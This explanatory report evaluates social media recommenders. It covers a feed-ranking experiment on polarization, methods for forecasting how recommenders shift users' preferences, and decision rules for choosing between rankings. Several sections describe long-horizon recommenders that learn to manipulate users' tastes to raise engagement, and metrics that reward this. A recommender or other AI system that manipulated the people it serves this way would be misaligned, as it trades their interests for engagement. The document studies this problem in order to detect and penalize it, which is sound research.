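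More than 250,000 people started the screening questionnaire, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Recruitment cost over $400,000, more than 80% of which went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. Researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each of the other groups.

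The group sizes listed in the paper add up to 9,709, which is 323 more than the 9,386 participants it reports, because they include people who supplied data through the extension but never completed the first survey. Those 323 people can contribute to the results on time spent but not to those on attitudes.

The extension altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and the experiment ran for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. People answered the last survey in mid-January, so they had used the new rankings for less than six months by then. The two rankings based on Google's classifiers began on September 6. The other three began in early October on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook.

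### The pooled results

The main analysis compares everyone who got a new ranking with the control group. For the survey outcomes, it compares how much each group's answers changed after the new rankings began. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Experience on the platforms | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 |
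| Well-being | −0.003 SD | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Empathy with the other party | 0.012 SD | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 SD | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | −0.34 to −0.05 |

The polarization index combines thermometer ratings of each party's voters with answers about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The gap between the two thermometer ratings averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankings reduced it by 1.5 degrees. On its own, that reduction narrowly misses statistical significance. People became slightly warmer toward the opposing party and slightly cooler toward their own, but neither change is significant.

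The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares this 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found. However, Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the opposing party, not the gap in warmth between the parties. The two measures can differ because a feed can also change how people feel about their own side. For example, Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose made readers view their own side 0.08 SD more favourably.

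The evidence that the new rankings made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) listed ten primary outcomes in a plan registered before the experiment began. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 40%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.5%. The result for experience meets this stricter threshold, with a p-value of about 0.2%, but the result for polarization, at about 2.4%, doesn't.

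The experience index is based on people's reports of whether, in the past two weeks, they had connected meaningfully with others, learned something useful, encountered something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. A worse score could therefore mean that people got less out of the feed, saw more that they disliked, or both.

The effect on news knowledge may also have differed by party. Knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who didn't identify with or lean toward the Democrats, and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 SD among those who did. The researchers had planned this comparison, but it was one of many between subgroups, so another experiment would need to confirm the difference.

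### What happened to time spent

The paper's title says that the new rankings reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement". That holds for X, where time spent in the browser rose by about 11%, but time on Facebook fell by about 7%. For comparison, two months of Netflix's improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, so Facebook's managers would probably consider a 7% loss very large. Total time on all three platforms, the measure the researchers had named in advance, fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of nearly 5%.

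The pooled figures for time also seem to reflect only two of the five rankings. They almost exactly match the separately published results for the two rankings based on Google's classifiers. This is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days from their start date. The control group's start dates matched those of the two early rankings, which left few suitable comparisons for the other three. A simple average of all five would be an increase of 0.13 minutes on X and decreases of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit.

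### Results for each ranking

Changes in polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and changes in time are in minutes a day. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | X | Facebook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** | **−0.37** | **−0.22** |
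| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** | **−0.46** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 | **−0.38** | −0.04 |

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best of the five, since it reduced polarization without detectably worsening people's experience. It also raised people's general trust in others. But the experiment was too small to rank the five reliably, and Stray and colleagues note that even the two versions of Uprank Bridging don't differ significantly in their effects on polarization.

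The results give little support to bridging-based ranking in its strict sense. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, and it reduced time on X. The ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would value, and the researchers didn't systematically check those predictions against real people's views. A version based on actual approval from both sides might do better.

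Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, though it doesn't select for bridging. Its main purpose was to improve news knowledge, but it had no detectable benefit there. Stray and colleagues suggest that some rankings may have made people's experience worse because they showed negative news, or because they replaced familiar political posts with content from accounts people don't follow. Add News removed nothing, so only the first explanation fits it well.

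### Could the experiment detect so small an effect?

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. An estimate has to be at least about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

Take 2,700 people in the control group and 6,700 with new rankings, and suppose that polarization has an SD of 1. If the researchers simply compared the two groups' averages at the end, the standard error would be:

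√(1/2,700 + 1/6,700) ≈ 0.023

An effect of 0.027 is barely larger than that, so the experiment would detect it only about 22% of the time. Most of the noise comes from lasting differences between people, some of whom dislike their opponents far more than others do. Taking each person's first answer into account removes much of it. If first and later answers have a correlation of 0.85, the standard error falls to:

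0.023 × √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.012

But that calculation assumes that everyone answers a later survey, and only 53% did. With about half the people, the error rises again:

0.012 / √0.53 ≈ 0.0165

| Design | Standard error | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare averages at the end | 0.023 | 22% |
| Adjust for first answers | 0.012 | 61% |
| Adjust for first answers, with 53% answering later | 0.0165 | 37% |

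To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need later answers from about 14,600 people, which means recruiting about 27,500 if 53% respond. They had hoped to recruit about 15,000 and, at best, keep 80% of them to the end. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

Yet the published standard error is 0.012, which is what we would expect if nobody had dropped out. This is most likely because the index has an SD below 1, since it averages four standardized answers and an average varies less than its parts. The published results for the parts support this. Warmth toward the opposing party rose by 0.025 and warmth toward one's own party fell by 0.028. Half the sum of these changes is 0.0265, which matches the reported 0.027. The two parts have SDs of about 0.84. If they are uncorrelated, the index has an SD of about 0.6, and the effect is about 0.045 SD rather than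 0.027.

The thermometer supports this, because a drop of 1.48 degrees in a gap with an SD of 35 is 0.042 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.045 SD with 80% power requires follow-up answers from about 5,300 people. Stray and colleagues had about 5,000, so their experiment was about large enough for the effect it found, but not for an effect of 0.027 SD. Evaluators comparing effects in SDs should first check which SD each study divided by.

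Dropout can also bias the estimate. Suppose the new rankings made some people 0.5 SD more hostile, and these people, 5% of those who would otherwise have answered, skipped the later surveys. The rankings would then look about 0.025 SD better than they were. There is no sign of this. Response rates to later surveys differed by only 0.3 percentage points between people with new rankings and the control group, and the same kinds of people answered in both. Excluding people who removed the extension in their first week can't have caused bias either, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up.

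### Phones, friends and creators

The extension worked only on computers, and participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browsers it tracked. About half reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the experiment probably left most of what they saw unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a platform also changed its phone app. That is plausible, but the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure, since it didn't in the experiment on X.

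An experiment on a few thousand scattered users also misses effects on their friends, who would see fewer hostile posts if those users shared fewer. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials on individuals are poorly suited to outcomes that arise from interactions between people, such as the polarization of a society. Stray and colleagues accept that their design measures only the direct effect on each person. A platform could measure more of the indirect effects by changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with other communities. An extension could do this only if it reached most members of each community.

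Politicians, journalists and other creators had no reason to respond to the experiment, because it barely affected the size of their audiences. If a platform adopted one of these rankings permanently, creators might write more constructively to reach more people, as Stray and colleagues hope. They might also add a personal story and a respectful phrase to otherwise divisive posts, since the classifiers score only the text. Creators' responses could therefore strengthen or weaken the ranking's direct effect.

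### Does a change of one or two degrees matter?

Both teams express their results in years. The gap between Americans' feelings toward the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so narrowing it by 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect easier to picture but also makes it sound larger than it is, since 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the gap. The average could also mean either that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees or that one person in twenty moved by 30 and the rest didn't change.

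Stray and colleagues' best argument is that the effect can continue, because a platform can apply a ranking to all its users for as long as it likes. They cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly single sessions, had an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but they doubt that such effects last or that the methods could reach many people. The experiment only partly supports their argument, because it didn't run for years and didn't survey people after the extension stopped altering their feeds.

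It also matters whether affective polarization is the right target. Many people worry about it because they expect it to lead to political violence or weaken support for democracy. The new rankings didn't detectably change support for partisan violence, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how closely that support is related to dislike of the other party. If people are no less willing to support violence, the main benefit is that they dislike each other slightly less, which an evaluator would have to weigh against their slightly worse experience on the platforms.

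### The ethics of steering attitudes

These experiments deliberately change how people feel about politics. Participants consented to changes in their feeds, but the researchers couldn't tell them which changes without influencing their answers. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, including some who had spent a week with a feed that made them angrier and colder toward their political opponents.

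Piccardi and colleagues reply that platforms already control what people see, and that they inserted only posts already on X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing, partly because of concerns about censorship. The intervention was therefore mild, but there is still the question of who should decide which attitudes a feed encourages. Even a definition of hostility that applies equally to both parties can affect them unequally. The language model flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds.

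The censorship objection applies more strongly to Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts that people would otherwise have seen. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict less destructive, not eliminate it or impose agreement. Someone who thinks anger at the other party is justified may still object to a company reducing that anger without asking, even if they would welcome a calmer feed in general.

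Letting people choose the ranking answers much of this objection. Stanford University (2025) presents the extension from the experiment on X as a step toward giving users more control over their feeds. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps select or create rankings like these. However, the people most hostile toward their opponents may be the least likely to choose such a ranking.

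## Forecasting preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

The tests described so far have people use a recommender and then measure how they changed. If the recommender changes their tastes in a way they would have objected to, the evaluator finds out only after it has happened. A forecast estimates the change before anyone uses the recommender, based on records of how people responded to earlier ones.

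### The incentive to make users easier to satisfy

A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement can increase it by making users easier to satisfy, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, even if nobody intends this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some tastes bring more engagement than others, because the platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. If past data show that certain recommendations lead to more engagement weeks later, the system can learn to make them without representing why they work.

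Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter raised this concern in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), as did Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Evans and Kasirzadeh named the problem "user tampering" in 2021. One proposed remedy was to keep recommenders myopic, so that they optimize only for the user's next response, but such systems can still change users' tastes by accident.

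Platforms have meanwhile moved toward recommenders that plan ahead, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that, in a test on a video platform with 40 million users, a system that planned ahead within each session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a system that considered one step at a time. In late 2024, the Chinese company Kuaishou gave 20% of its short-video users a system that optimizes the long-run value of each user's relationship with each author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*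 (2026) also reports significant gains at Pinterest from training the home feed on later rewards.

Planning ahead increased viewing in these tests, but the results don't show whether the system found better videos or changed what people wanted. Luo and colleagues attributed a lasting rise in use in the sleep-reminder campaign to the system discovering tastes that people already had, so a rise in viewing isn't enough to show that tastes changed. The incentive to change tastes should also be weaker in a system that plans within one session than in one that plans over months, because tastes have little time to change in a single session. Platforms are building systems that have this incentive, but these tests don't show that any of them changes people's tastes to increase viewing.

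### Estimating preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, the vector u, and each item as a vector x of the same length. They calculate engagement as u · x, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, the first number might stand for documentaries and the second for short clips, so that a documentary is (1, 0) and a clip is (0, 1). For a user with preferences (1, 0), engagement is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 with the documentary and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 with the clip.

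A platform's records show which items each user saw and chose, but not what the user's preferences were. To infer preferences from choices, the researchers assume a choice model:

chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the options × e^(β × engagement)

where β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. If half the options are documentaries and half are clips, the user above picks a documentary 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

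The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network on past options and choices. From everything a user has seen and chosen so far, the network estimates their current preferences, and the choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of their next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.
2. Give the network one user's history, and let the new recommender produce the next set of options.
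3. Draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, add it to the history, and estimate the user's preferences again. Repeat this as far into the future as the forecast has to reach.
4. Run the simulation many times for many users and average the results.

Earlier work on this incentive assumed that researchers knew how users' preferences change. Here the network learns this from the records, so researchers have to assume only the choice model.

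The current recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences. The researchers therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. An evaluator can then simulate how those preferences would have developed if the person had used the new recommender from the start.

### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

A forecast of where preferences will go doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They choose some paths that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and flag a recommender for investigation if it leads users far from them. The distance is:

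distance = the sum, over all time steps t, of the expected value of (uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ)

Here uₜ stands for the user's preferences under the new recommender, sₜ for their preferences on the safe path, and xₜ for the item they choose under the new recommender. The formula compares the user's engagement with that item to what it would have been if their preferences had followed the safe path.

The researchers use two safe paths. In one, the user's initial preferences stay fixed. The other follows what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be how preferences develop in someone who could examine the whole catalogue and choose freely from it. Since no such person exists, they substitute a user whose recommender picks items at random.

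Suppose a user starts with preferences (1, 0), and a new recommender shifts those preferences to (0, 1) before the user chooses a clip. With a random feed, the preferences would have drifted to (0.8, 0.6).

| Preferences used to judge the clip | Engagement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Induced by the recommender (0, 1) | 1 | |
| Initial (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Natural drift (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The natural baseline forgives more than half of the change, because the user would have come to like clips to some extent anyway.

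The distance shows whether the person on the safe path would have valued what the user is now watching, not how far the user's tastes have moved. If the same user had chosen an item that was half documentary and half clip, with the vector (0.7, 0.7), engagement would be 0.7 under both the initial and the induced preferences, so the distance would be 0 even though the user's tastes had reversed. An evaluator who also wants to know how much the user has changed should compare the two preference vectors directly.

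Carroll and colleagues also use these quantities for training. They train a "penalized" recommender to maximize the sum of engagement under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. The clip above scores 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the recommender had let the user drift to (0.8, 0.6) and offered a matching item, the total would be 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8.

### Results with simulated users

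Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. The users' preferences were directions on a circle, and at each step users tended to adopt more "convenient" preferences, ones they expected the feed to satisfy better. The researchers also made users with some preferences choose more predictably than users with others. In the earlier example, a user whose β is 4 chooses the item they like 98% of the time instead of 73%, so a recommender gains engagement by moving users toward preferences that make their choices more predictable.

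The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. With the random feed, preferences stayed spread out and drifted in a different direction. The table shows total engagement over a simulated history.

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
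|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A team that measured only current engagement would pick the long-horizon system, even though it has the lowest sum of the four. The items its users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their initial preferences.

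The penalized long-horizon system has by far the highest sum, but the researchers trained it to maximize that sum, so its score is evidence that the training worked, not that users were better off. Its engagement is also 30% lower than the unpenalized system's (5.28 versus 7.49), although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Its items suit users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the system is to some extent serving preferences that users no longer hold.

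All these figures assume that the evaluator knows exactly how users' preferences change. In a more realistic version, the researchers used the trained network both to train the recommenders and to score them. The forecast still put the two long-horizon systems in the right order, but it made the harmful one look better than it was:

| | Forecast sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.17 | 3.36 |
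| Penalized long-horizon | 15.15 | 15.52 |

Nearly all of the error for the harmful system came from one of the three parts, the forecast of engagement by natural preferences, which was 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The forecast of current engagement was 6.49, close to the true 6.40. The network predicted how users would respond to the recommender much better than it predicted what they would have wanted without it. A real platform could check the predicted responses against later clicks, but clicks would never reveal the error about natural preferences.

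### Where the forecast can go wrong

A random feed is a doubtful baseline for how preferences would shift naturally, because it still reflects the choices of whoever filled the catalogue. If 90% of a platform's videos are clips and people's tastes move toward what they see, a random feed would move a documentary lover's preferences from (1, 0) to about (0.1, 0.9). A recommender that turned the same person into a pure clip lover would then be only 0.1 from the "natural" path. That small distance would reflect what creators upload more than what the person would have come to want. An evaluator can reduce the problem by sampling equally from each kind of content, or by using several baselines and checking whether the recommenders' ranking changes.

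The choice model is harder to replace. Suppose a user picks documentaries over clips 73% of the time when the options are evenly split. If β, which measures how strongly engagement affects choices, is 1, they get 1 more unit of engagement from a documentary than from a clip; if β is 4, the difference is only 0.25. Both values of β fit the choices equally well, so an evaluator can't tell from the data which is right. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up under a somewhat wrong choice model, and that a worse model also predicted choices less accurately, which gives an evaluator some warning. But accuracy can't be used to distinguish between models that predict the same choices.

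Real people may also choose for reasons that the model leaves out. If a user values documentaries more but picks a tempting clip, the method will record a preference for clips. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) considers people who deliberately ignore some recommendations because they don't want their tastes to change. The choice model would treat this caution as a lack of interest. The simulated users also can't close the app, since they have to pick something from every set of options. The simulation therefore leaves out the engagement a recommender would lose by driving real people away.

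The method's preference vector represents whatever makes a person choose an item at that moment, including their beliefs about it as well as their taste. When Ruth discovered that cooking videos could teach her a quick dinner, her vector would have moved toward cooking in much the same way as when she came to love puff pastry. The distance would include learning as a preference shift, so the penalty would discourage learning as well as changes in taste.

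The training records can also be too narrow. The network has to predict responses to recommendations that no earlier system made, so it needs data from varied recommenders. If earlier recommenders rarely showed someone a category they liked, as Luo and colleagues believe happened with celebrity videos, the network would also miss that taste. If the new recommender then showed the category and the person watched it, evaluators could mistake an existing taste for a new one. Showing everyone a small share of randomly chosen items would help.

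The researchers say their simulation demonstrates that manipulation can happen. They designed it so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users. The simulated users adapt to their feed, and some tastes make them more predictable than others. The results can't show how often real platforms have these features or how large the effect would be.

Like Kanwal and Tran's limit, the penalty also discourages changes that people welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, but they don't want a system that tries to prevent preferences from changing. Their framework lets the evaluator partly remedy the problem by adding any change a user has asked for to the list of safe shifts.

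### Borrowing models of change from psychology

A forecaster can start from effects that psychologists have measured, instead of learning from records how preferences change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn three such effects into formulas in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They criticize an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' paper for basing its simulated users on an economic theory without discussing whether the theory applies to people using a recommender.

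The first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often:

change in preferences = γ × (item − current preferences)

With γ = 0.1, a documentary lover at (1, 0) who sees a clip moves to (0.9, 0.1). After seven clips, they are at about (0.48, 0.52) and slightly prefer clips. After ten, they are at (0.35, 0.65).

The second is hedonic adaptation, in which people's feelings return to a personal baseline whatever they see:

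change in preferences = γ × (baseline − current preferences)

If the clips stopped and the user's baseline was (1, 0), the same γ would move their preferences back to about (0.77, 0.23) in ten steps. When both effects operate at once and are equally strong, a user who sees only clips settles at (0.5, 0.5). If mere exposure is ten times as strong, as in one of the paper's simulations, the user settles at about (0.09, 0.91).

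The third effect is operant conditioning. An item that turns out better than the user's recent average pulls their preferences toward it, and a disappointing one pushes them away. The published formula for this surprise effect subtracts in the wrong order, so implementing it as written would draw simulated users toward disappointing items. In simulations, a recommender that kept serving the favourite item raised the user's expectations until the item could no longer exceed them. The user then lost interest in everything for a while before a new favourite emerged. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that platforms look for them in their data, because their absence would count against the formula.

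The experiments behind these effects had conflicting results on whether repetition makes people like something more. In one that the paper reviews, people rated product shapes about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with each additional viewing. In another, three 15-second viewings lowered people's happiness with a painting by about 12 points out of 100. A forecaster who picked the wrong effect would therefore predict a change in the wrong direction.

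Data from music streaming suggest that both can be right at different times. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) found that people's interest in songs new to them rises over the first few plays, peaks and then declines. *Ex2Vec* (2023) found the same pattern for new albums, but for classic rock, which many listeners already knew, the chance of listening fell with every play. The mere exposure formula can't produce a peak on its own, because it only moves people closer to what they hear. The decline also matters for how platforms interpret listening records, because many recommenders treat repeated plays as increasingly strong evidence that someone likes a song. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption, using 11 million interactions on the streaming service Deezer.

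This is some of the best evidence of tastes changing with exposure on a real platform, but it doesn't establish a preference shift. People may play a new song more often because they are finding out what it is like, and the later decline may be boredom that would pass after a month without the song.

Curmei and colleagues also show that a recommender can score well on measures of variety by moving people's tastes. They simulated one that recommends only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. Under mere exposure, this keeps users circling through the whole range of content. It produced higher engagement and more diverse consumption than a standard method that provably trades off the two optimally when tastes are fixed. A team that tracked engagement and diversity would therefore have preferred the recommender designed to keep users' tastes moving.

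The three formulas are untested on real recommender data, so evaluators should not rely on any one of them alone. They are more useful for checking how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. If a new recommender shifts users' preferences further than the old one under every plausible formula and strength, the forecast is worth acting on. If the result changes with γ, the evaluator has to measure γ before relying on the forecast.

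### Simulating the feedback loop

Other forecasts simulate how choices and recommendations influence each other, without modeling preferences. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight recommenders this way, using real records of Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening by 366. In each simulation, users took a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained monthly for two simulated years.

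At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, however, purchases across all users became more concentrated on a few products. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 when all products sell equally to nearly 1 when a few account for all sales. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. With the same recommender on Last.fm, the added variety came mostly from people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played, rather than from discovering new ones.

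Each simulated user's consumption became less varied month by month. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop narrows people's consumption and that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. But the narrowing occurred at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. At that rate users never took a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused the narrowing there. The users' own habits are a likelier cause, since 40% of the items they considered when choosing for themselves were ones they had often chosen before.

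The measure may also contribute, because it is a Gini coefficient of how often a person has consumed each item in their history. Suppose someone buys coffee and one new product every month. After two months, they have bought coffee twice and two other products once each, which gives a coefficient of 0.17. After a year, it is 0.42. Their habits haven't changed, but the coefficient keeps rising as if their purchases were becoming less diverse. Counting only the latest month's purchases would avoid this.

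Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect, and in that comparison the users who took more recommendations had more varied consumption. A feedback-loop simulation should always include a run without recommendations, and its result should be the difference from that run. Even then, it forecasts only what people will consume, not how their preferences will shift, because the simulated users have no tastes apart from their past choices and the popularity of items.

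### Language models as stand-in users

A language model can play a user with a described personality and history, respond to recommendations and explain its reactions. This seems to remove the need for a formula for how preferences change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a site that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate films in those genres higher and films in very different genres lower.

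The paper presents this as a replication of the exposure effect, but calls for further validation. It compared the simulated users with a psychological theory, not with people who had browsed the same pages. A simpler explanation is that a language model whose memory is full of action films may infer that the character it is playing likes them. That would produce the expected result whether or not real people react this way.

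*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models simulated users' psychology explicitly, with three internal states that stand for mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the user's self-image. Each item changes these states according to a formula. The researchers compared 500 simulated users with 500 real ones on the same recommendations. The real users clicked 30.0% of the time and the simulated ones 29.6%. The simulated rate fell to 27.8% when the simulated users had no memory, and to 25.0% when they had neither a memory nor a user profile.

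Matching an average is a weak test, because two groups can both click 30% of the time without ever clicking on the same item. Simulated users matched real ones less closely on individual items. The correlation between how often the two groups chose each item was about 0.5 for magazine subscriptions, but only 0.12 to 0.19 for films. A forecast of preference shifts would need the three states to correspond to something in real people's minds, and the system to predict which of two recommenders would do better in a live test, but Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish either.

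The most demanding comparison with real behaviour comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. They collected three months of activity by 200 Kuaishou users, including videos, live streams, shopping and conversations with customer service. Eleven language models had to predict what each person did next. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, while three human annotators who saw the same kind of information averaged 56.11. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The kinds of error are more instructive than the scores:

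- The simulated users were too active. Real people took actions such as liking or buying in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models greatly overestimated these rates. A forecast with such users would miss people who lose interest and leave.
- They were too alike. For real people, the variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87.
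- They were too pleasant. Real customers often complained angrily, while the simulated ones stayed neutral or polite.

The lack of individual differences among simulated users is the most serious of these for forecasting preference shifts. Suppose a recommender would leave 95% of people unchanged and give 5% a taste they would have objected to. If every simulated user resembles the average person, the simulation may contain nobody from the 5%, in which case the recommender will pass the evaluation.

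Chen and colleagues also compared real users with the synthetic people in a set of long-term conversations that another team had generated. On average, 63% of a real person's topics over two consecutive days appeared on only one day, compared with 17% for the synthetic people. Synthetic people whose interests hardly vary are a poor starting point for studying how interests change, although day-to-day topics aren't the same as preferences. The language models were tested only on predicting single responses to a fixed history. Nobody checked whether their errors would grow or cancel out over weeks of interaction with a recommender that adapts to them.

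### Checking a forecast against people

A model must predict clicks correctly to forecast preference shifts well, but that isn't enough, as the error in Carroll and colleagues' natural baseline shows. Checking the forecast directly requires a small experiment. Before it begins, the evaluator records the model's predictions for two substantially different recommenders. Consenting users then get one or the other at random for several weeks. Afterwards, both groups receive the same information about the same items and rate how much they want each one.

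The evaluator should compare the forecast with the simplest alternative, a prediction of no change. Suppose the model predicts that users of the new recommender will rate clips 2.0 points higher than users of the old one, and the real difference is 0.5. The model has the direction right, but its error of 1.5 points is three times the error of predicting no change. It might still be useful for ranking recommenders, which the evaluator could test by repeating the experiment with several pairs. But its forecasts wouldn't yet be accurate enough to set a limit on how far a recommender may shift its users' preferences, or to decide how much engagement to give up to stay within that limit.

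## Deciding between recommenders when the measures disagree

When evaluators survey users, test their knowledge and forecast changes in their tastes, they will often find that a new recommender does better than the old one on some measures and worse on others. A team that looks at ten outcomes without a rule for choosing between the recommenders can nearly always find an outcome that favours the system it already prefers. Evaluators should therefore write down the rule before seeing any results.

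### One outcome to improve, and limits on the rest

A workable decision rule specifies:

- one primary outcome that the new recommender has to improve, chosen to fit the welfare standard
- a limit for every other important outcome, which is the largest loss the evaluator will accept
- a horizon, the date on which the evaluator will read the results
- a holdout group, a random share of users who stay on the old system after the launch, to reveal slow effects

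The ten primary outcomes of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suit research into what rankings do, but they don't settle which ranking to adopt. Stray and colleagues first listed "meaningful connections" and "experiences" on the platforms as separate outcomes, but later merged them because the questions came from one questionnaire. Merging them is reasonable, but in a decision rule it could determine whether a ranking stays within a limit, so the rule has to define each index exactly.

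If the primary outcome is affective polarization and users' reported experience may fall by at most 0.05 SD, Add News fails, with an estimated loss of 0.068 SD. The estimated loss for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is 0.016 SD, which is within the limit and not statistically significant. But if the standard error is 0.02, which is consistent with the published significance levels, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.055 to a gain of 0.023, so the data don't quite rule out a loss beyond the limit.

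A careful evaluator would require the whole confidence interval for the loss to stay within the acceptable limit. Accepting any loss that isn't statistically significant favors small experiments, which rarely detect losses.

A test has to run long enough to capture the slowest outcome that matters. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months, and infer that they probably measured lasting effects. But when Facebook removed quality terms from some users' feeds, the negative effect took two years to appear. Setting the end date in advance also prevents a team from stopping the test when the results happen to look good. If a change has no effect and a team checks the results ten times at equal intervals, it has about a 19% chance of seeing a statistically significant result at least once.

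### Keeping some users on the old system

Companies usually test each change for a few weeks against the version just before it. Suppose a team launches twelve changes in a year, each of which raised daily use by 0.3% in its own test. The sum is 3.6%, but some of those results were due to chance and some of the effects will have faded. If a holdout group that kept the old system all year has only 1% lower daily use at the end, the changes together achieved less than a third of that sum. The evaluator can also survey both groups about their beliefs and tastes, which may take a year to diverge. The old system has to keep learning from new data during the year, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of outdated training data.

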